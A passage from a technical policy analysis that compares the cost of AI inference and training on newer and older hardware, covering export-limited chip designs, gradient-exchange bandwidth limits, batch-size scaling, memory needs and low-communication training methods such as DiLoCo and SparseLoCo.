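Part of the hundredfold gap comes from number formats, since the new racks computed in 4 bits and the H100s in 8. When both used 8 bits, the GB300 led by a factor of 65, so the smaller format accounts for a factor of about 1.5. In later SemiAnalysis results, also with both at 8 bits, the GB200 rack produced 16 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 at 77 tokens per second per user, and 20 times as many at 100.

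The B200 and GB200 have the same computing silicon, so comparing them isolates the effect of the links between chips fairly well. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the GB200 rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as one in an eight-chip B200 server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token. Batches at that speed are small enough for eight chips to handle the whole job, and the delay of each message matters more than bandwidth.

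Fast links between chips can matter more than a newer chip. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*, eight-chip B300 servers cost 4.5 times as much per token as the older GB200 rack at the lowest of three speeds, and 1.5 times as much at the highest.

Links and number formats therefore explain only a small part of the gap at 116 tokens per second per user. The rest comes from newer silicon and its software, although a B200 has only a little over twice the H100's arithmetic speed, memory and bandwidth. The most likely explanation is that the H100 system was near its top speed, where small differences turn into large ratios. The H100's smaller memory also widened the gap. Eight H100s have 640 GB, less than half as much as eight B200s. That is too little for R1's 671 billion weights at one byte each, so the model has to span several servers and use the slower links between them.

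Software could move these limits. Multi-token prediction cut the GB300 rack's cost at 150 tokens per second per user from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. TileRT runs the whole decode process as one continuous operation. With it, an eight-chip B200 server reached 340 tokens per second on GLM-5.1, compared with 181 for the best earlier rack result, but served only one request at a time. Software may improve ordinary service on older chips less, because Patel and colleagues saw no change in one set of H200 results over four months and judged them close to the theoretical peak.

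### When an ordinary server keeps up with a rack

SemiAnalysis now also replays real sessions of coding agents, in which most of each prompt is already in the cache. The table compares the cost per million tokens on eight-chip servers and on racks. The figures come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* and *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, and, for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.5, from its more recent *Agentic inference costs*.

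| Model and workload | Tokens per second per user | Eight-chip server | Rack | Server cost ÷ rack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | 70 | $0.037 (B300) | $0.009 (GB300) | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | 111 | $0.073 (B300) | $0.028 (GB300) | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | 151 | $0.121 (B300) | $0.179 (GB300) | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 200 | $1.410 (B300) | $2.096 (GB300) | 0.7 |
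| Kimi K3, coding agents | 57 | $0.112 (B300) | $0.082 (GB300) | 1.4 |
| Kimi K3, coding agents | 154 | $0.303 (B300) | $0.189 (GB300) | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, coding agents | 100 | $0.001 (B300) | $0.001 (GB300) | about 1 |
| Qwen3.5, 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 100 | $0.044 (B200) | $0.069 (GB200) | 0.6 |

Model size alone doesn't determine how much the rack helps. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, yet some readings show the rack helping Kimi K3 less at moderate speeds. Other readings show the opposite. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, at 50 tokens per second per user, serving DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $0.011 on both the B300 server and the GB300 rack, while serving Kimi K3 is 2.7 times cheaper on the rack.

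A single cost reading deserves little weight because engineers keep tuning the software. The cost of V4.1 Flash on both systems fell by 56 percent from early October. Rounding to a tenth of a cent could also hide a real difference. SemiAnalysis warns that its cost figures for systems that run prefill and decode on separate chips count only one of the two groups of chips, which makes comparisons with other systems uneven.

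All the chips in this table are close to the leading edge, so it measures the benefit of rack-scale links rather than the penalty for using weaker chips. That benefit ranges from none to about a factor of four. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a rule that would allow fast links only within groups of chips. Groups of around a hundred chips might be small enough to obstruct large training runs but would still be large enough for the wide expert parallelism described here.

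### Chips designed around export limits

US export rules have limited a chip's total processing performance (roughly, arithmetic speed weighted by the size of the numbers), the bandwidth of its links to other devices, and its processing performance per unit of chip area. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for the best inference designs within those limits. Their optimized designs were 4 percent faster at prefill and 27 percent faster at decode than a restricted baseline chip. The difference makes sense because the limits directly restrict arithmetic but leave designers free to improve the memory.

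Those percentages are gains within the rules, so they don't show how much the rules slow a chip down. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) helps show this by simulating eight H100s running BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion parameters. Halving the arithmetic capacity lengthened decode by only 22 percent, and removing nearly a fifth of the cores lengthened it by about 2 percent. Cutting memory bandwidth by 40 percent lengthened prefill by 17 percent.

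Halving arithmetic speed would slow prefill far more than decode, nearly doubling prefill time. Cutting memory bandwidth by 40 percent would mainly slow decode, where each read of the weights would take two thirds longer. A rule that limits only arithmetic therefore leaves decode speed largely unaffected. But the simulated decode batch held 64 requests, and arithmetic would matter more in the much larger batches that leading providers use.

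### Work that can wait

Much inference doesn't need high interactivity. When a company classifies a million documents overnight, nobody watches the output, so the operator can run large batches at low speed. This saves substantial money even on new chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that a B200 server running R1 produces a million output tokens for about $0.56 at 50 tokens per second per user, but for around $4 at 125.

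The gap between chips is also much smaller for bulk work. CloudRift's *Blackwell Dominates* compares eight-chip servers running three large open models, with 8,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens per request. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card without NVLink, cost 1.4 to 1.7 times as much per output token as the B200, and the H100 cost 2 to 2.7 times as much. CloudRift rents out GPUs, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. A fully tuned rack would probably have cost less per token than the single B200 server, which would make the gap larger.

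The workstation card does worse when users want quick answers. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts its cost per token on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 at 6 to 7 times the B200's. Another SemiAnalysis reading, at 121 tokens per second per user, puts the card's cost per token at 17 times that of a GB300 rack.

Smaller models with few users are even easier to serve on weaker hardware. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates that an Apple M4 Max computer can generate 10 to 11 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. An H100 would generate about 90, but the device costs twenty times as much. For one person, the Apple machine produces tokens more cheaply. The H100 becomes cheaper per token once enough people share it, just as a rack needs hundreds of simultaneous requests to justify its price.

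Background agents can often tolerate delays, which suits weaker hardware, but their prompts can be long. SemiAnalysis reports a median prompt of 140,000 tokens for its coding sessions. Up to about 99 percent of those tokens can come from the cache, so a weak chip can skip most of the prefill if there is somewhere to store the cache. With DeepSeek-V3's compression, the cache for 140,000 tokens would take up nearly 10 GB, about a third of an RTX 5090's memory.

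Manufacturers could also build chips for users who can tolerate slow responses. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) proposes a decode chip with modest arithmetic capacity and a large amount of ordinary memory. The chip would be slow for each user, but factories could make it without the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that leading-edge accelerators need, which are sold out into 2026–27.

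### Prices under a cap

The cost ratios above apply when buyers can get leading-edge chips at today's prices. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a GB300 at $2.31 per hour and an H100 at $1.17. If the GB300 rack produces 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar, its hourly cost would have to reach about $22 before the H100 matched it on cost per token. A strict cap could raise prices that much, since developers would also want the scarce chips for training. Weaker chips would then be competitive for ordinary inference, but at about ten times the present cost per token, or more if their own prices rose too.

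Scarcity doesn't change how many weaker chips a job needs or how much power they draw. At 40 tokens per second per user, replacing one GPU in a new rack takes roughly 15 H100s, which together can draw more than 10 kilowatts.

### Substitution ratios by type of inference

The next table gives approximate ratios at present prices. Where the benchmarks report only costs, the number of chips follows from SemiAnalysis's hourly prices.

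| Type of inference | Weaker and stronger hardware | Ratio in cost | Ratio in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 70-billion-parameter model | Apple M4 Max for an H100 | 0.4 | 8–9 |
| Bulk work, large models | RTX PRO 6000 for a B200 | 1.4–1.7 | 4–5 |
| Bulk work, large models | H100 for a B200 | 2–2.7 | 3–4 |
| Interactive use, 397-billion-parameter model | RTX PRO 6000 for a B200 | 6–7 | 15–18 |
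| Ordinary chat, very large model (40 tokens per second) | H100 for a new rack | about 10 | about 15 |
| Fast service, very large model (77–100 tokens per second) | H100 for a GB200 rack, both at 8 bits | 16–20 | 25–32 |
| Premium speed, very large model (116 tokens per second) | H100 for a new rack | 65 | about 100 |
| Speeds beyond the weaker system's limit | Any | None | None |

These ratios depend on the required response speed and the size of the model. Once a service has enough users to fill its systems, adding more doesn't raise the ratios, but advances in the newest hardware do. NVIDIA says its next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, delivers up to 30 times the GB300 rack's output per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user. That speed favors the new rack, but if ordinary users come to expect such speeds, today's chips will substitute for the newest ones much less well than the table suggests.

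## Why a frontier training run needs fast links and large memory

All the chips in a training run work on one set of weights and must keep those weights in sync at every step, unlike the chips in a growing inference service.

### One training step

In each step, every replica runs a forward and a backward pass on its own share of the batch. It keeps many of the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, for the backward pass. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and produces a gradient, which holds one number per weight showing how the error would change if that weight changed.

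Each replica computes its gradient from only the text it has processed, so the replicas exchange their gradients and average them. An optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes, then updates the weights. Because all replicas start with the same weights and apply the same average, they end the step with identical weights.

In ordinary training, the next step can't start until the average includes every replica's gradient, so all the replicas wait for the slowest one. Low-communication training lets the replicas' weights diverge for a while and corrects them later.

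For DeepSeek-V3, a step took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the company's 2,048 GPUs finished one roughly every 20 seconds.

### How fast the links must be

Replicas usually average their gradients with an operation called all-reduce. In the common ring version, each replica cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are replicas. The pieces travel around the ring, and each replica adds its own values to them. After one lap, each piece holds the sum from all replicas, and a second lap delivers these sums to every replica. With *R* replicas, each one sends and receives 2(*R* − 1)/*R* times the size of the gradient (*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, 2026). For more than a few replicas, that is about twice the gradient's size.

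Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that no all-reduce of this kind can move less data, although network switches that do the adding can cut each GPU's traffic by about half.

The required link speed follows from comparing this traffic with the arithmetic in a step. Let *N* be the number of weights in a dense model, *B* the batch size in tokens, *C* the run's total speed in FLOP per second, and *b* the bytes per gradient value.

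- The arithmetic takes 6*NB*/*C* seconds, at 6 FLOP per weight per token.
- Each replica has to send about 2*bN* bytes.
- To finish sending within the time the arithmetic takes, it needs a link speed of at least 2*bN* ÷ (6*NB*/*C*) = *bC*/(3*B*) bytes per second.

This is a minimum because it assumes that the exchange overlaps perfectly with the arithmetic, but a replica can't send gradients before the backward pass has produced them. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, counts only the backward pass as available time, which makes its condition one and a half times as strict.

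A training run on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. With a batch of 60 million tokens and two bytes per gradient value, each replica needs about 440 GB per second of bandwidth to exchange gradients. That would take nine InfiniBand links of the kind DeepSeek used, or about 60,000 home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

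The size of the model cancels out of the formula because a model twice as large has twice as many gradient values to send, but its arithmetic also takes twice as long. The required bandwidth does rise with the total speed of the run. If a developer doubles the number of chips to finish sooner, each step has half as much time for the same exchange. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest data centers could train at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that speed and with the same batch, each replica would need 3.3 TB per second of bandwidth.

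Mixture-of-experts models need even faster links. The replicas have to exchange gradients for all the weights, but only the active weights add computation that can run during the exchange. The required bandwidth is therefore multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions, that ratio is 18, which raises the requirement from 440 GB per second to about 8 TB per second.

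Data centers can supply this much bandwidth because a replica usually spans many chips, each with its own link. In the first example, if 64 chips share a dense replica, each has to send only about 7 GB per second. *How To Scale Your Model* finds that developers can use data parallelism alone across many of Google's TPU v5p accelerators, which have fast direct links. Each chip needs 850 to 2,550 tokens of the batch to stay busy, so a batch of 40 million tokens could occupy up to about 47,000 chips.

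By the same calculation, an RTX 5090 gaming card running at peak speed on a home connection would need to process about 19 million tokens per step for its computation to take as long as its gradient exchange. A batch of 60 million tokens would keep only three such cards busy, even if the model fitted on each of them.

### When more chips stop helping

When the links are slower than the formula requires, the exchange sets the pace. The run then takes at least

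number of steps × 2*bN* ÷ link speed.

This expression includes neither the number of replicas nor the speed of their chips. Once a run reaches this limit, adding replicas doesn't shorten it, and the substitution ratio stops being meaningful.

Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which replicas train DeepSeek-V3 over home connections, with nothing done to reduce the traffic. For each update, a replica must move the gradient for 671 billion parameters twice, at four bytes per value, which takes about eight days over a 60-megabit-per-second link. The run has about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. If replicas had to synchronize within ten minutes over the same link, they could train a model of only about 600 million parameters.

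The illustration assumes that each replica has a single home link, so it is too pessimistic for a replica spread over hundreds of homes. Such a replica has other problems, though, because its cards have small memories.

### Why larger batches are only a partial escape

Doubling the batch halves the required link speed, because the replicas do twice as much arithmetic between exchanges. A developer with slow links therefore has good reason to use very large batches.

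Larger batches eventually waste text. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps needed. Once the estimate is precise, adding more text improves it little. The critical batch size is the size at which this waste becomes significant. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, define it as the batch size at which training takes 20 percent more steps than perfect scaling would predict.

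An older formula, which McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018, makes the trade-off easy to calculate. If a model needs *S* steps and *E* tokens to reach a given level of error, then

(*S*/*S*ₘᵢₙ − 1)(*E*/*E*ₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1.

*S*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest possible number of steps, *E*ₘᵢₙ the smallest possible number of tokens, and *E*ₘᵢₙ/*S*ₘᵢₙ the critical batch size. A run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. If the developer then makes the batch ten times larger, the steps fall from 2 to 1.1 times their minimum, while the tokens rise from 2 to 11 times theirs. The run needs 45 percent fewer exchanges but five and a half times as much arithmetic. Even an arbitrarily large batch could not cut the exchanges by more than half from their number at the critical batch size, which is little help to a developer whose links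 are thousands of times too slow.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that this formula fails under a now common training schedule, which keeps the size of the updates constant for most of the run. In their experiments, small batches needed less text to reach a moderate error, but larger ones needed less to reach a low error. They replace the critical batch size with an optimal one, which uses the least text and grows as the error falls. Their result favors larger batches late in training, but the obstacle remains because their formula also has a minimum number of steps.

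*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. Developers can therefore start with a small batch and enlarge it during training. Doing so let a model with one billion parameters reach a slightly lower error in 43 percent fewer steps.

Larger runs can also use larger batches. Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and hardly at all with the size of the model, so it may not grow as fast as the runs do. Suppose a developer makes a run 100 times larger by training a model ten times as large on ten times as many tokens. Finishing in the same time requires 100 times the total speed. The next table shows what several proposed rules for the growth of the critical batch size imply for the links.

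| Rule for batch size | Batch grows by | Required link speed grows by |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cautious assumption: compute to the power 1/6 | 2.2 times | 46 times |
| Zhang and colleagues: tokens to the power 0.47 | 3.0 times | 34 times |
| Schaipp: tokens to the power 0.57 | 3.7 times | 27 times |
| DeepSeek's rule of 2024: compute to the power 0.33 | 4.5 times | 22 times |

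In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted the third rule to a large set of training runs. The last two rules describe the batch size that gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of text, which isn't quite the same as the critical batch size. Under all four rules, batch size grows much more slowly than the size of the run, so larger runs need faster links.

The numbers are uncertain, since most of the experiments used models of about a billion parameters or fewer. For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, the rules Schaipp compares give optimal batches from about 14 million to about 99 million tokens. DeepSeek's batch of 63 million is within that range, but the rules don't show whether the company could have doubled it without using much more compute.

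### What training keeps in memory

Inference needs 0.5 to 2 bytes per parameter for the weights. Training with Adam, a widely used optimizer, needs about 16. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a method of dividing this memory among GPUs, gives the breakdown:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight used in the forward and backward passes
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, so that very small updates don't vanish in rounding
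- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, which Adam uses to set the size of each update

The total varies with the software. *How To Scale Your Model* counts 10 bytes, because it leaves out the gradient and stores the weight only once. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, notes that some software also keeps gradients in 32 bits, which brings the total to 20.

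At 16 bytes per parameter, a 24 GB card can hold the training state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For inference, the same card could hold a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight.

| Parameters | Weights for inference at 4 bits (GB) | Weights for inference at 16 bits (GB) | Training state (GB) | RTX 5090s needed to hold the training state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.75 | 3 | 24 | 1 |
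| 7 billion | 3.5 | 14 | 112 | 4 |
| 70 billion | 35 | 140 | 1,120 | 35 |
| 671 billion | 336 | 1,342 | 10,736 | 336 |

These figures leave out activations. *ZeRO* reports that they take about 60 GB for a 1.5-billion-parameter model processing 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens. Developers can reduce this to about 8 GB by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds a third to the computation. They can also process the batch in small portions and add up the gradients before updating the weights. Even then, a model would have to be somewhat smaller than 1.5 billion parameters to leave room for activations on a 24 GB card.

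The training state is harder to shrink. Some optimizers keep coarser averages, but *ZeRO* warns that this may affect how well the model learns. Moving part of the state to the computer's main memory also frees space on the card, but transfers could take half the training time in earlier systems that did this.

### Why splitting the model brings the traffic back

A developer whose GPUs each have too little memory for the training state has to divide it among several of them. *ZeRO* does this in three stages. In its example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, each GPU needs 120 GB without any division. Dividing the optimizer's data and the 32-bit weights reduces that to 31.4 GB, dividing the gradients as well reduces it to 16.6 GB, and dividing the 16-bit weights too reduces it to 1.9 GB.

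In the last stage, each GPU stores only a small part of the model and fetches the rest layer by layer, once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. It then passes on its gradients. *ZeRO* calculates that this takes 1.5 times the traffic of ordinary data parallelism. Each GPU's traffic also depends on the size of the whole model, however small its own share is. In the run at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, each GPU would need a link of about 670 GB per second. Because it needs so much bandwidth, the method solves the memory problem only for GPUs with fast links and leaves those with slow links worse off.

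Tensor parallelism moves activations instead of weights, but the chips can't continue until the data arrives. Gradient exchange can tolerate slower links, because a chip can send the gradient for one layer while it computes the next. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that for most models, even the TPU's fast links support tensor parallelism over only about 8 to 16 chips before communication becomes the bottleneck.

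Pipeline parallelism sends the least data, but it needs a large batch to work well. The developer cuts the batch into *m* portions and feeds them through the *P* stages one after another. In a simple schedule, each stage is idle for (*P* − 1)/(*P* − 1 + *m*) of the time. With 16 stages, that is almost half the time for 16 portions and 9 percent for 150. Better schedules can nearly eliminate the idle time, but they still need about twice as many portions as stages. Each replica has to cut its portions from its own share of the batch, and the batch can only be so large, so adding replicas leaves fewer tokens for each pipeline.

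Large runs therefore combine the methods. Falcon-180B, a dense model from 2023, was trained on 4,096 GPUs arranged as 64 replicas. Each replica had eight pipeline stages, and tensor parallelism split each stage's computation across eight GPUs.

The 5,000-year example is fairer if each replica of DeepSeek-V3 is split across 336 gaming cards in separate homes, and each card exchanges gradients only for its own two billion parameters, at two bytes per value. The exchange then takes about 18 minutes per step instead of eight days, or about eight years over 235,000 steps.

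But one expert layer has about 11 billion parameters, and its training state takes up nearly 180 GB, so six cards would have to share each layer and tokens would travel between homes to reach their experts. Each token would generate about 13 MB of traffic in the forward pass and about as much again in the backward pass. For a batch of 63 million tokens, this traffic would occupy all 336 links of a single replica for about a week. Sharing the batch among 1,000 replicas would cut this to about 11 minutes, but it would require 336,000 cards. Adding more replicas could shorten the 11 minutes further, but not the 18 minutes that the other traffic takes. Since both kinds of traffic use the same links, their times add up, and the run would last about 13 years, compared with less than two months on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s.

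This estimate ignores delays between homes, which would lengthen the run, and compression, which would shorten it.

### The 2024 estimate of a limit for data centers

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled training on NVIDIA's data-center GPUs and found that even the best links eventually become too slow as runs grow. For each size of run, they searched for the best combination of parallel methods that would finish in three months. They set the limit at the size where the GPUs' efficiency fell below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models on H100s, the limit was about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

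Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, published alongside the paper, estimated that the largest known run at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that runs would reach the limit in about three years. It also showed that the limit depends heavily on batch size.

| Assumption | Largest efficient three-month run, dense model (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| V100, NVIDIA's flagship of 2017 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
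| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, with NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, with batches growing as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| H100, with batches growing by DeepSeek's rule | 3 × 10³³ |

The A100 is older than the H100 but can be used efficiently in slightly larger training runs. A server of H100s has about three times the arithmetic speed of a server of A100s but only twice the network bandwidth, so it runs short of data sooner. A developer would need about three times as many A100s to match the H100s' arithmetic speed. Slow links and small memory are therefore the main handicaps in frontier training, and chips that are weak only in arithmetic can still be decent substitutes.

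The limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP now looks too low. In the simplified version of the model, the limit rises with the square of the batch size, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assumed to be 4 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 used 63 million, which would raise the limit about 250 times if nothing else changed. NVIDIA has also extended NVLink from 8 GPUs to 72, a step towards the fourth row of the table. The largest data centers of late 2025 could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, about an eighth of the original limit.

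Latency sets a harder limit at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Larger models need more training steps, and each step requires a minimum number of sequential operations, each with a delay of a few microseconds. At the limit, these delays alone fill a three-month training run, so more chips or wider links no longer help. This limit also rises if developers can use larger batches.

### Slow and failing machines

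The calculations so far assume identical machines that never break down. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph make the same assumption and acknowledge that it makes their results optimistic.

A developer can compensate for a chip with slow arithmetic by giving it a smaller share of the batch. A slow link is harder to compensate for, because each replica has to exchange a complete gradient no matter how little text it has processed. In the model of volunteer training in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021), the group computes gradients at the combined speed of its members but averages them at the speed of the slowest member. According to the paper, one participant with a poor connection can slow training by orders of magnitude in systems that expect similar machines.

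One system for training with volunteers' computers lets each computer work at its own pace until the group has processed a full batch, and gives more of the averaging work to computers with fast connections. Forty volunteers used it to train a language model together. The model was small by today's standards, and each computer had to be able to process the whole model.

Failures become more frequent as the number of machines grows. If each machine has a 0.1 percent chance of a fault during a step, 1,000 machines complete 37 percent of their steps without a fault, and 10,000 machines complete only about one in 22,000. Diskin and colleagues used several hundred volunteers and found that most steps involved at least one participant with network trouble, so averaging over the whole group at once would have failed more often than it succeeded. They had the computers average in small, changing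 groups instead, so that a fault affected only one group.

Machines in data centers are far more reliable, but a frontier run uses many more of them. Operators regularly save the training state, and after a failure they replace the faulty machine and return to the last saved copy. This loses the work every machine has done since that save, whereas a failure in inference interrupts only the users of one replica. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect failures to be manageable even in clusters of a million GPUs.

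Weaker chips make failures more frequent because the same run needs more of them. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. A run on 10,000 H100s would then have a failure about every four hours. Matching their peak arithmetic speed would take 47,000 RTX 5090s, and a run on those would have a failure about every 56 minutes, even if the gaming cards were as reliable as the H100s.

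## How far training over slow links closes the gap

The estimates so far assume that replicas exchange a full gradient at every step. In low-communication training, replicas instead train alone for many steps, compress what they send, and keep computing while the data travels. Together these changes can cut the link speed that training needs by a factor of a thousand or more, but they help much less when chips have slow arithmetic or small memories.

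### Training alone for many steps

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe how a round works:

1. Every replica starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each replica trains alone on its own data for *H* steps, using an ordinary optimizer such as Adam. This is the inner optimizer.
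3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the starting ones. For replica *m*, the difference Δₘ = θ − θₘ is the accumulated update from all *H* steps.
4. The replicas average their differences to get a single update, Δ.
5. An outer optimizer uses Δ in place of a gradient to change θ, and all replicas begin the next round from the result.

If the outer optimizer only subtracted Δ, the new weights would be the average of the replicas' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each outer update also includes part of the earlier ones, and directions that recur across rounds count for more. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that adding momentum produces a much better model than plain averaging.

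Each exchange in DiLoCo involves as much data as an exchange in ordinary training, but happens only once every *H* steps. Charles and colleagues simulated how fast the links between data centers must be for the chips to spend half their time computing and half waiting.

| Model | Ordinary training (Gbps) | Exchange every 10 steps (Gbps) | Every 100 steps (Gbps) | Every 300 steps (Gbps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
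| Dense model, 10 billion parameters | 104.8 | 16.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 126.5 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 323.8 | 49.4 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

The last figure for DeepSeek-V3 is still about 28 times the upload speed of a typical home connection. DiLoCo also works best with larger batches than ordinary training does, which gives the chips more arithmetic to do between exchanges. In the formula Charles and colleagues fitted to their results, the best batch size doubles from one replica to eight.

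### Compression and error feedback

Replicas can also send less in each exchange. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, and sparsification sends only the largest entries of the update. Both lose information, and with sparsification, an entry that is never among the largest would never reach the other replicas.

Error feedback fixes this. Each replica keeps whatever it didn't send and adds it to its next update:

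message = compress(β × leftover + update)

new leftover = β × leftover + update − message

Here β is slightly below 1, so very old leftovers fade. Suppose β is 0.95, one entry of the update equals 1 in every round, and only entries above 3.5 are large enough to send. The stored value grows from 1 to 1.95 to 2.85, then reaches 3.71 in the fourth round, when the replica sends it.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used this approach to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Their optimizer, SparseLoCo, comes from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). SparseLoCo divides the update into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends the 64 largest from each. Each entry sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so each replica sends 14 bits for every 64 weights. Uncompressed 32-bit values would take 2,048 bits,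 about 146 times as many.

Local steps and compression multiply. Ordinary training needs a link speed of at least *bC*/(3*B*), where *b* is the bytes per gradient value, *C* the run's total speed and *B* the batch size. With *H* local steps and compression by a factor of *k*, this becomes

*bC*/(3*BHk*).

The run on 100,000 H100s needed 440 GB per second for each replica, or about 60,000 home connections. Taking thirty local steps between synchronizations reduces that to about 15 GB per second. SparseLoCo also compresses the data 73-fold relative to the 16-bit values in that example, which reduces the requirement to 0.2 GB per second, or 27 home connections.

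That result is too optimistic for large numbers of replicas. The formula assumes that replicas can add up their updates while passing them around a ring. With SparseLoCo, each replica picks different entries to send, so every replica downloads the compressed updates of all the others. This is manageable with twenty replicas, but with a thousand, each would have to download about fifty times as much.

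Some methods tolerate more compression than others. When Douillard and colleagues reduced updates to 4 bits per value, the model's error rose by only 0.09 percent, but at 2 bits it rose by 32 percent. SparseLoCo works with 2 bits, probably because error feedback corrects the rounding in later rounds.

### Streaming and asynchronous exchange

Local steps reduce the total data sent but not the peak load on the link. The link is idle for most of each round, and then every replica sends a complete update at once while its chips wait.

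Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. In Douillard and colleagues' experiments, each of the 24 fragments synchronized once every 24 steps, so the replicas sent one fragment at every step. They kept training during the two steps it took the averaged fragment to come back. The total traffic is the same as sending all the weights once every 24 steps, but it is spread almost evenly across those steps.

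DiLoCoX combines two of these ideas, compression and overlapping exchange. Its developers, quoted in *Import AI 418* (Clark, 2025), say it could train a model with 107 billion parameters over links of 1 gigabit per second, 357 times as fast as ordinary gradient averaging. Most of that ratio reflects how slow ordinary training is on such links, so it doesn't mean that DiLoCoX comes close to the speed of a data center.

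In Streaming DiLoCo, replicas still have to wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait, so a replica that breaks down doesn't stop the others. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever replicas are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the combined result.

Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight replicas, their system used 88 percent of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could drop and re-admit failed chips. This matters for runs on weaker hardware because they have more frequent failures.

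### Splitting a model between home computers

All the DiLoCo variants require each replica to hold the whole model and its training state. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1,150 GB, the combined memory of 36 RTX 5090 gaming cards. If the cards holding one replica are in different homes, they have to exchange data during every step, however rarely the replicas synchronize with each other.

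Pluralis, a company that trains models on pooled hardware, addresses this with pipeline parallelism and compressed activations. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. The activations for one sequence of about 4,000 tokens total 67 MB and take 5 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If every layer is on a different machine, a single forward pass takes almost three minutes.

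Pluralis therefore changes the model itself. It restricts some weight matrices so that the activations passing between machines always lie in a small shared subspace. Each machine can then send far fewer numbers, from which the next machine reconstructs the activations without loss. This makes the data sent about 100 times smaller and reduces the 5 seconds to 0.05. The restriction could limit what the model can learn, but according to Snewin, restricted models of about 8 billion parameters perform much like standard ones.

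Machines that hold the same layers also have to average their gradients. Pluralis compresses these gradients by approximating each large matrix as the product of two thin ones. Its 64-fold compression shrinks the gradient for one layer from 800 MB to 12.5 MB.

Pluralis tested the system with more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, some on connections as slow as 80 megabits per second. Machines dropped out so often that in some rounds a machine could average with only 10 percent of its partners. The company let training continue after these failures and had the machines average a small part of their weights every five steps to keep the copies from drifting apart.

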